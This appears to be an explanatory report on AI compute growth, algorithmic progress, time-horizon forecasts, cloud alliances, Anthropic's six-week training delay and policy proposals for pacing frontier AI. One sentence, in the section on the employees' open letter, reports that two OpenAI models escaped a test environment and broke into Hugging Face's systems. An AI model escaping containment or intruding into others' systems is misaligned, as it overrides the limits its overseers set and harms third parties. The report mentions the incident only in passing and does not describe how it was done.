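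All these uses compete for the same chips, so a company can hide a shortage for a while. Epoch AI pointed out in 2025 that a company whose total compute was growing more slowly could still enlarge its training runs fivefold a year for another year or two by taking chips from other work. It would then have fewer chips for experiments and would later develop fewer new methods.

### How much of past progress came from better methods?

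Researchers compare better methods with added compute by estimating how much computation each method saves. If a new method reaches the same performance with a third of the calculations, it has the same effect as tripling the number of chips. Multiplying the actual compute by this gain, here three, gives the effective compute.

On this measure, *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimated that methods improved about 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023, or 2.8-fold a year. Training compute grew about ten-million-fold over roughly the same period. On a logarithmic scale, methods contributed just under 40% of the growth in effective compute. A later analysis by Parker Whitfill suggested that the 22,000-fold estimate might be about ten times too high, because better methods and larger training runs tended to arrive together.

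Gundlach and colleagues tried to find out what produced the 22,000-fold gain. They trained small models with modern methods, replaced individual components with older ones and measured how much more compute the models then needed. Together, the changes they tested accounted for a gain of less than tenfold. Adding published estimates for other improvements, such as better data, still left the total below 100-fold.

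Most of the missing gain seems to depend on scale. Before 2017, many language models were LSTMs, networks that process text one piece at a time. The transformer, which Google researchers introduced that year, can process a whole passage at once. At the compute typical of 2017, switching to transformers reduced the compute needed by a factor of about 77. Extrapolating to the compute typical of 2023 gives a factor of 352. The second largest gain, a factor of 3.7 in 2023, came from a better rule for dividing compute between network size and data. With smaller improvements included, the total gain is about 3,360-fold, and the two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of it on a logarithmic scale.

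This makes it hard to say how much progress came from compute and how much from methods. The transformer's advantage grew from 77-fold to 352-fold because companies trained larger models, not because the method itself changed. The measured rate of progress also depends on which model is used for comparison. A series of ever larger modern transformers seems to gain 63% a year in efficiency from its methods when compared with LSTMs, but its advantage over a slightly simpler transformer stays constant at twofold.

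The largest transformer in these experiments had 29 million weights, while the largest version of Meta's Llama 3.1 has 405 billion. The 352-fold figure therefore relies on a long extrapolation, and a small error in the measured exponents would change it considerably. *Algorithmic progress in language models* had also looked for scale-dependent gains in published results and judged them negligible.

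Even if the extrapolation is right, it mostly concerns a switch that happened in 2017. Gundlach and colleagues also compared an early transformer with a modern one and found that the later improvements helped about equally at every size they tested. They did not test reinforcement learning or other recent methods, so their results are stronger evidence that past gains needed scale than that future gains will.

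*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* uses an extreme formula to show what scale dependence could mean:

capability = min(*A*, *T*) × *T*

Here *A* is the quality of the methods and *T* is training compute. Suppose both are 100, so capability is 10,000. If researchers then raised *A* to 1,000, capability would stay at 10,000 until the company had more compute. But the paper also suggests that researchers may have found methods suited to large scale because compute was growing so fast. If chips had been scarcer, they might have looked for methods that worked well with fewer.

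### What would slower growth in compute cost?

Suppose a company's compute grows fourfold a year and its methods improve threefold, so its effective compute grows twelvefold. (Estimates for methods range from about 2.1-fold to 3.5-fold.) The table shows how the pace of progress changes if growth in compute falls to twofold a year. The pace is the logarithm of yearly growth in effective compute divided by the logarithm of 12.

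| | Compute, per year | Methods, per year | Effective compute, per year | Pace | Years to a 1,000-fold gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the slowdown | 4× | 3× | 12× | 100% | 2.8 |
| Methods improve independently | 2× | 3× | 6× | 72% | 3.9 |
| Methods slow in proportion | 2× | 1.7× | 3.5× | 50% | 5.6 |
| Methods speed up enough to compensate | 2× | 6× | 12× | 100% | 2.8 |

In the third row, growth in compute falls from a factor of 4 to a factor of 2, which is half as much on a logarithmic scale. Progress in methods slows by the same proportion, from a factor of 3 to the square root of 3, or about 1.7.

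The two assumptions would differ even more if compute stopped growing altogether. Progress would continue at 44% of its original pace if methods improve independently of compute, but it would stop if their improvement depends entirely on growing compute. The truth probably lies in between, because researchers can improve some methods with the chips they already have. The scenario in the last row would require methods to improve about 1.6 times as fast on a logarithmic scale, a speedup of the kind automated research might bring.

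### What do time horizons measure?

Effective compute is hard for outsiders to observe, so many forecasters use the time horizon, a measure METR introduced in 2025. METR gives people and AI models the same tasks, mostly in software, and defines each task's length as the time skilled people need to complete it. It then fits a curve of each model's success rate against task length. The time horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%. A model with a ten-hour horizon fails about half of the tasks that take skilled people ten hours, though it may finish its own work in minutes.

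From 2019 to 2025, the longest time horizon doubled about every seven months, or grew 3.3-fold a year. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that it was doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing tenfold a year. The best public models had reached a horizon of 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers.

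The choice of tasks affects these numbers. When METR (2026) replaced and added tasks in January, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55% and its estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%. The doubling time since 2023 shortened from 165 to 131 days, although the models had not changed. METR had also timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and estimated the times for the rest.

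Another difficulty is that the tests have too few tasks that are hard for the best models. In January, Cotra, who works at METR, predicted that the longest time horizon would be about 24 hours by the end of the year. By early March, METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was already 12 hours, but with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) then considered her forecast much too low. November's estimate of 27 hours is close to that forecast, though it comes from different tasks.

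The November update added longer and more open-ended tasks. In one, AI models had to design new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. In another, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). A 27-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean that a model can replace a person for three working days.

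In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compares the benchmarks with work inside AI companies. He calculates that models succeed 80% of the time on real research tasks only when the tasks would take a person up to about 16 minutes at OpenAI or 9 minutes at Google. The task lengths projected from benchmarks are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. Part of the gap depends on whose work is timed, since an expert on a particular codebase can be up to ten times as fast as METR's testers. The rest is probably because real work is messier than benchmark tasks.

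Success at real tasks has still improved quickly. In October OpenAI's agents completed a larger share of four-to-eight-hour tasks than they had of two-to-four-hour tasks in March. At these fairly low success rates, the length of task they could handle more than doubled in seven months, though at METR's rate it would have nearly quadrupled. Naam finds much slower growth at 80% success, so reliability may be improving more slowly than the headline figure suggests.

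### A forecast of a compute slowdown

In November 2025 Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, calculated how a slowdown in compute would affect time horizons. They assumed that a model's horizon depends on effective compute, and that compute for experiments is the only input that limits the search for better methods. This gives two equations, in which growth means the yearly increase on a logarithmic scale:

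growth in horizon = *γ* × (growth in training compute + growth in methods)

growth in methods = (*λ*/*β*) × growth in compute for experiments

The number *λ* measures how much extra experiments help, and *β* measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. If training and experiments each keep a constant share of a company's compute, both terms in the first equation grow in proportion to the company's total compute. Halving growth in compute therefore halves growth in the horizon, as in the third row of the table above.

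To estimate *γ*, Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, whose members share nearly the same methods. They found a value of about 0.45, which means that ten times the training compute makes the horizon about 2.8 times as long. They estimated that better methods multiply effective compute by 3.5 a year, with a very wide 95% interval of 1.9 to 37. If training compute also grows fourfold a year, effective compute grows 14-fold and the horizon grows by a factor of 14<sup>0.45</sup>, or about 3.3, which matches the old doubling time of seven months.

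They then applied the model to OpenAI's spending projections, under which compute growth slows from about 2028. In this scenario, AI systems reach a one-month time horizon at 50% success in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% success the delay is seven years, because that milestone comes later and more of the progress toward it happens while compute growth is slow. The delays are even longer if extra compute brings diminishing returns.

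The assumption of a fixed link between compute and horizons already looks wrong, though the slowdown is too far off to check. Under the model, horizons grow tenfold a year only if compute grows about 15-fold a year, and no leading company is known to have managed that. If compute grew fourfold and *γ* stayed at 0.45, methods would have had to improve about 40-fold in a year to produce the same tenfold growth. More likely, reinforcement learning, longer thinking and better tools changed how much horizon a company gets from its compute.

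Whitfill and colleagues also ruled out a large contribution from AI researchers. In a version where research labour matters and staff numbers grow 1.6-fold a year, halving growth in compute still cut growth in horizons by about 45%. But AI agents can increase research labour much faster than hiring can. If they made it grow fourfold a year while compute growth fell from fourfold to twofold, the same formula would have horizons growing at about 85% of their original pace. This assumes that extra labour remains useful without many more chips, which economists still dispute.

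*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced time horizons, gave a forecast closer to what has happened. It predicted that limits on compute would slow progress somewhat, and that more investment in methods would make up part of the loss. It also predicted that AI would take over a substantial part of AI research once time horizons reached tens of hours.

A working month is about 167 hours, so going from a 27-hour horizon to a one-month horizon takes 2.6 doublings. At 3.6 months per doubling, models would get there around September 2027. Halving growth in compute today would lengthen the doubling time to 5 months if methods improve independently of compute, which would move the date to around the end of 2027. If methods slow in proportion, the doubling time would be 7.2 months and the date would be mid-2028. A slowdown that begins in 2028 would not delay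 this milestone if the recent trend holds until then.

### Did compute or AI cause the recent acceleration?

METR attributed most of Anthropic's acceleration to AI, not to faster growth in training compute. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, objects that compute for experiments also matters. If AI makes researchers more productive, they have more ideas to test, so their company has a strong reason to give them more chips.

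Tadepalli uses a formula in which progress is proportional to labour<sup>0.55</sup> × compute<sup>0.45</sup>. If AI makes a team four times as productive, the team progresses about 2.1 times as fast with the same chips. If it also has four times the chips, it progresses four times as fast, but AI accounts for only part of the speedup. He calculates that AI's share at Anthropic would fall below half if the company had increased research compute in this way.

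Naam's argument shows what Anthropic had reason to do, but not that it did so. The company's compute spending was already growing fast before the acceleration, but its quarterly bill rose by almost 80%, from about $5.5 billion in the second quarter of 2026 to $9.9 billion in the third. Some of that increase only reflects the high price of short-term contracts. Naam mentions a separate analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who also find that spending and other inputs seem to explain much of the acceleration.

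Outsiders can't settle the matter from the redacted report. METR says in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* that much of the evidence Anthropic removed had several plausible interpretations. METR estimated an overall speedup of 1.3-fold to 3-fold, according to Infobae. Cotra told Mother Jones that the debate urgently needs much more and better evidence (*The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?*, 2026).

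### Have the alliances sped up progress?

Anthropic's early revenue covered only a small part of its compute bill. Without Amazon, Google or other investors willing to spend as much, it could not have trained frontier models. OpenAI depended on Microsoft in the same way. If methods work better at scale, the extra compute these investors funded also made every new method more valuable. It may also have helped researchers recognise the best methods.

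Suppose that, without alliances, a company's compute had grown twofold a year for three years instead of fourfold. It would have ended up with an eighth of the compute. If its methods had still improved threefold a year, it would have been about 10 months behind. If that improvement had slowed in proportion to its compute growth, it would have been 18 months behind.

The whole industry would probably have lost less time than that. Google's researchers introduced the transformer two years before Microsoft first invested in OpenAI, and Google and Meta can pay for frontier research from their own profits. Without the alliances, some of the chips that went to OpenAI and Anthropic would have gone to Google and Meta instead, so the alliances changed who had compute more than how much existed. Still, long-term contracts encouraged suppliers to build more, and competition from OpenAI and Anthropic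 probably pushed Google and Meta to spend more on AI.

Some recent gains also came from sources other than larger models. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus attributes much of the recent improvement in time horizons to tools that run and check a model's code. Researchers could have developed many of these tools with far fewer chips. But agents that use them need a lot of compute at inference to work through long tasks and check their own results, so a company short of chips would have benefited less from the same tools.

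### Which comparisons could separate compute from methods?

Comparing the leading companies tells us little about how much progress depends on compute. At the end of 2025, OpenAI had about one and a half times as much compute as Anthropic. With *γ* at 0.45, training on that much more compute would lengthen the time horizon by only about 19%, less than a month of progress at the recent pace. Differences in skill, data and release dates can easily hide such a small effect.

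Chinese developers are a better comparison, because export controls have left them with much less compute for reasons unrelated to their methods. If they kept pace with the leaders for years, that would suggest methods matter more than compute. But they can read published American research and train on the answers of American models, so their progress partly depends on other companies' compute.

Comparing periods within one company avoids some of these problems. Anthropic's compute rose sharply in mid-2026, partly because it rented SpaceX's Colossus site. If Anthropic published how much of the new capacity went to training, experiments and customers, outsiders could check whether its models began to improve faster some months later. They would also need to know how heavily its researchers used AI over that time, since that use was increasing too. A deliberate pause in large training runs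 would also be informative if research on methods continued.

OpenAI recently published the perplexity of its base models over time, Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *AI #197*. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token. A base model has not yet gone through post-training, so the figures leave out the effects of reinforcement learning and tools. If OpenAI also disclosed the compute used to train each model, researchers could estimate how much its pre-training methods had improved.

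The most direct test would be to train four models, using a 2020 method and a 2026 method at each of two sizes. If the newer method saved the same proportion of compute at both sizes, its benefit would not depend on scale. If it saved a larger proportion at the larger size, slower growth in compute would also reduce the gains from better methods. At Grok 4's estimated cost per calculation, a run of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP would cost about $1 million, so a frontier company could repeat Gundlach and colleagues' comparison with far larger models for a few million dollars.

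## Do the alliances leave room for competitors, or for slowing down?

Chips that go to OpenAI and Anthropic under long contracts are not available to anyone else. The five leading American labs probably used a little less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and they all want more. Other developers still follow some months behind, with far fewer chips.

### How far behind are open models?

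The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, so anyone can download, run and change it. In May 2026 Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests, the gap was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. It had widened slightly since October 2025, according to *The Epoch Brief* of 1 June.

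The lag is longer for some skills. In October 2026, GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, was as good at hacking as the best closed models had been six to seven months earlier, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports an estimate of four to seven months from a British government institute. GLM-5.3 could still turn Firefox security fixes that users had not yet received into working attacks, for about $1,000 each.

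*How far behind are open models* found a lag of 4 to 6 months on public tests but 8 to 10 months on private ones. Developers can train on public test questions, deliberately or by accident, so private tests are probably the better guide.

Following the leaders takes much less compute than leading. The table uses Epoch AI's estimates.

| Model | Released | Open weights? | Training compute, in FLOP | Index score |
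|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | No | 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> | 147 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | No | 6.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 150 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | Yes | 4.2 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 146 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | Yes | 5.8 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 148 |

Less than seven months after Grok 4, Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored about the same with roughly 1% of the training compute. The scores could be off by several points, and Epoch AI calls its compute estimates for Grok 4 and GPT-5 speculative. But even if Grok 4 used only a tenth of the compute Epoch AI estimates, Kimi K2.5 would still have needed far less. At Grok 4's cost per calculation, Kimi K2.5's final training run would have cost less than $6 million.

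### Who lacks the chips?

Every model that led Epoch AI's index from 2023 to the start of 2026 came from the United States. Epoch AI calculates that Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of 4 to 14 months. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that China has access to 2.8 million H100-equivalents, about an eighth of the world's compute, with a 90% range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. The estimate includes smuggled chips and compute that Chinese companies access through the cloud. OpenAI alone had 1.74 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025.

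Huawei's Horinger data centre in Inner Mongolia has about 81,000 H100-equivalents and 170 megawatts of computing equipment, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*. It has about 7% as much compute as the world's largest AI data centre and about a quarter as much as SpaceX's first Colossus site. Horinger cost $6.4 billion, or $38 billion per gigawatt, the same rate as a typical American site. But each gigawatt supports only about half as many H100-equivalents as OpenAI's did at the end of 2025, so Huawei pays roughly twice as much for the same compute.

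Huawei's biggest problem now is memory. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei in 2026, and that growing Chinese production will cut this to 11 times as much in 2028. But over the same period, Nvidia's advantage in computing power per gigabyte of memory will grow from almost threefold to ninefold. These figures imply that Nvidia will produce roughly 200 times as much computing power as Huawei in 2026 and about 100 times as much in 2028.

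Universities have also fallen behind. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that companies' share of the computing power in known AI supercomputers rose from 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025. Academics can still study and adapt open-weight models. A group of universities could perhaps pay for a final training run like Kimi K2.5's, but it would struggle to pay for the staff and the earlier experiments that such a run requires.

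New companies can raise much more than a university, but still not enough to compete at the frontier. The $2 billion that Thinking Machines raised in 2025 would have covered less than three weeks of Anthropic's compute bill in the third quarter of 2026.

### What have competition authorities found?

In January 2025, staff at the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) published a report on Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. The FTC had ordered all five companies to provide information. Its staff found that the cloud companies had received shares, some rights to revenue, and either some say over the AI companies' decisions or some exclusive rights. The AI companies had to spend much of the investment on their partners' cloud services.

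The staff warned that such deals could leave other start-ups short of chips and engineers, make it expensive for an AI company to switch cloud providers, and give the cloud provider sensitive information about a competitor. The staff did not conclude that anyone had broken the law.

Switching cloud providers has since become easier. OpenAI now buys compute from several of Microsoft's competitors, and Anthropic can use chips from four companies. The worry about start-ups looks more serious than it did in 2025, because OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly want most of the TPUs that Google will ship in 2028 and 2029. The concern about sensitive information remains, as Anthropic acknowledges in its prospectus.

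Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) examined five partnerships under merger law. It can review a deal once one company gains "material influence" over another, which can happen with far less than half of the shares. It can review the relationship again if that influence grows into control.

| Partnership | Decision | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and Mistral | May 2024: not a merger | Microsoft did not gain material influence |
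| Microsoft and Inflection | September 2024: a merger, but cleared | Inflection was not a strong competitor |
| Amazon and Anthropic | September 2024: outside the CMA's powers | Anthropic's British sales and the companies' combined market share were too small |
| Google and Anthropic | November 2024: not a merger | Google did not gain material influence |
| Microsoft and OpenAI | March 2025: not a new merger | Microsoft had had material influence since 2019, but had not gained control |

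These decisions left most of the FTC staff's concerns unresolved. Merger law deals with who controls a company, but a supplier can also hurt competition through its contracts. In July 2025 a CMA inquiry into the whole cloud market found that competition was not working well, and recommended that the CMA investigate whether Amazon and Microsoft were powerful enough to need special rules.

### Do the alliances create competitors?

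The best argument for the alliances is that they gave Google and Meta two strong rivals. In Epoch AI's May data, OpenAI's best model scored 159, Google's 157, Anthropic's 156 and Meta's 155. OpenAI and Anthropic could not have paid for models like these out of their early revenue. Customers have probably benefited too, for example from OpenAI's higher usage limits and Anthropic's price cut.

But both companies found their partners when joining the frontier was much cheaper. Microsoft's first investment in OpenAI was $1 billion, about what Anthropic spent on compute every nine days in the third quarter of 2026. A cloud company that wanted to build up a rival to them would also need chips, and it has already promised many of its chips to OpenAI and Anthropic. The alliances have probably added two companies to the frontier and made it harder for a third to join them.

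### Can a company slow down if it has to keep paying?

Anthropic has to pay about $71 billion for compute and infrastructure in the year to September 2027, or roughly $8 billion every six weeks. Even so, on 30 November 2026 it announced that it had postponed pre-training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January.

WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that Dario Amodei said Anthropic would use the delay to improve security and alignment (making AI systems act in line with human values and intentions). He said no particular incident had prompted the delay, and that it would last longer if Anthropic was not satisfied by January. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that the company was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety work and had fixed over 18,000 security problems in its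 own systems.

Anthropic could accept this delay because it was short of compute for both experiments and customers, and it can use the same chips for either. Its investors did not seem worried. The shares rose 15.9% that day, though part of the rise may have come from index funds that had to buy the stock because it was joining major indexes.

A long halt to all research would cost much more, because customers move quickly to better models and many would probably leave if competitors kept improving. As Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out, Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors". Zvi Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that Anthropic will not slow frontier development on its own, and that it expects to lose to its rivals unless it uses AI to build better AI.

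Tech Trenches also notes that the October prospectus had already mentioned a pre-training delay of more than a month. Nobody outside Anthropic had seen the original start date, and the company alone decides when the safety work is good enough.

### How much time does a six-week delay buy?

The alliances leave very little room for slowing down, according to the AI Futures Project, the research group behind AI 2027. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) estimates that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, though he thinks the group's model slightly underestimates the effect.

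The estimate is so low because Anthropic's other research continues. When pre-training starts in January, the company can use any better methods its researchers have found in the meantime. The main loss is that the researchers have to work with an older AI model for six weeks longer. If the new model would have made them 6% faster, for example, they would lose about two and a half days of progress by getting it 42 days late.

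Anthropic also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research that makes future models more capable. Amodei wants the law to make every frontier company wait 60 to 90 days. The table shows how much such waits would delay three milestones if companies applied them to every new model. The first two columns of results are Lifland's. The last comes from *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026), which used the same AI Futures Project model and so doesn't independently confirm Lifland's results.

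| Waiting period | AI that fully automates AI research | AI that can do nearly all office work | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days, for a 60-day wait |

Repeated delays have a larger effect than one late training run because they slow every round of AI-assisted research. The effect is still limited, since researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

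In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argued that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. None of these waits would provide that much time. Lifland thinks even a year or two would be too short, and wants companies to pause AI research while the United States tries to negotiate a slowdown with China.

His group also favours limits on the compute that companies may use for AI research. A rough estimate, based on the formula Tadepalli used for Anthropic's progress, is that halving research compute would reduce the pace to 73% of its previous level, so a year's progress would take more than 16 months.

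### Why did employees ask the government for help?

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies published a letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to control the pace of automated AI development. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing as controlling when developers in a country, or worldwide, build AI above a given level of capability.

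Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the employees, said they wanted the option of a slowdown (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They did not call for an immediate one. A week earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

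About 10% of Anthropic's staff signed the open letter, compared with 3% at OpenAI and 2% at Google, according to a count in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the letter. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risk of human extinction from AI, complained that the letter's wording played down that risk.

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the companies as facing a prisoner's dilemma. They might all prefer a slower race, but any company that slows down alone falls behind. Long contracts make slowing down alone riskier, because a company that loses customers still has to pay for its compute.

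The contracts would be much less of a problem if all the labs slowed down together. Research uses about two thirds of Anthropic's compute, so if every lab halved its research compute, Anthropic could roughly double the compute it uses to serve customers. Prices might fall as its competitors did the same, but the freed chips would still bring in some revenue, and no rival would be pulling ahead.

Competition law makes such an agreement difficult because it generally forbids competitors from agreeing to hold back their products. Amodei wrote in September that some useful forms of coordination were legally challenging and would need government support. David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's science and technology council, replied that AI companies do not need Washington's permission to slow down, according to *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (Bolt, 2026). Any one company can slow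 down by itself, but that does not solve the prisoner's dilemma.

### Are the proposed rules regulatory capture?

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes a law with five main elements:

- risk assessments, including before a company starts to train a new frontier model
- mandatory tests by government agencies or licensed outsiders
- independent evaluators who work inside the companies
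- the waiting period of 60 to 90 days
- government power to block models whose safety has not kept up with their capabilities

He opposes a general pause, partly because he fears that authoritarian states would build advanced AI first.

VandeHei and Allen (2026) report in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that OpenAI's leaders called for shared limits on the same day. They add that Amodei's first essay, eleven weeks earlier, had led to a voluntary agreement at the White House but no new law.

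Sacks calls the plan regulatory capture, meaning a company shapes the rules in its own interest. He argues that large AI companies can absorb the fixed costs of compliance, but businesses that make small custom models cannot. For example, a compliance cost of $50 million a year would be less than 0.1% of Anthropic's revenue at October's pace, but half the revenue of a start-up that earns $100 million.

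A start-up would have to pay for the tests only if the law covered its models. If the law applied only to models that cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train, nearly every company affected could afford the tests. But it would miss Kimi K2.5, which matched Grok 4 with about 1% of the compute. Lowering the threshold to include such models would bring in many smaller developers and make Sacks's objection much stronger.

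The waiting period and the blocking power would mostly restrict the companies with the most advanced models, including Anthropic, which is hard to explain as regulatory capture. Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) objects that Amodei's September essay left out liability, whose cost grows with the harm a product does. Amodei has since said that AI companies should remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they follow the new rules, and that states should be free to pass stricter laws (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*).

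Mowshowitz worries that the rules could be too weak. A company could write a risk report that satisfies the law without revealing much, so how well the rules work depends heavily on who checks the reports.

### Where could governments step in?

AI companies depend on a few suppliers, which gives governments several ways to enforce a limit. Hyperscalers own most of the world's AI compute, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*, and chip production depends on TSMC and three memory makers. A government could require cloud companies to report very large training runs, or chip makers to record their buyers.

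Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose an international agreement, led by the United States and China, that would limit the size of training runs. The two countries do not trust each other, so each would need ways to check the other's activity. Large data centres are hard to hide. For example, satellite pictures of cooling fans helped Epoch AI work out when parts of Horinger began operating. But such pictures cannot show whether the chips are being used to train a model or to serve customers, so inspectors would also need access to the sites or to records of how the chips were used.

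Governments have already intervened. In the summer of 2026 Anthropic suspended two of its models for several weeks to comply with US export controls, and OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6. Texas stopped new data centres from connecting to its grid.

A limit on compute would be harder to enforce if developers spread training over many smaller sites or found methods that need fewer chips. It would also be expensive, because few of Anthropic's large contracts let the company leave early. If a new law restricted training, Anthropic would probably still owe most of the money. Its suppliers and their lenders therefore have a reason to oppose strict limits too.

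The contracts therefore make a long pause by one company very unlikely. They are less of an obstacle to a limit on every company, especially one that restricts research but lets companies keep selling their existing models. Suppliers would still receive their payments, and the few firms that made the rapid growth possible could help enforce the limit.
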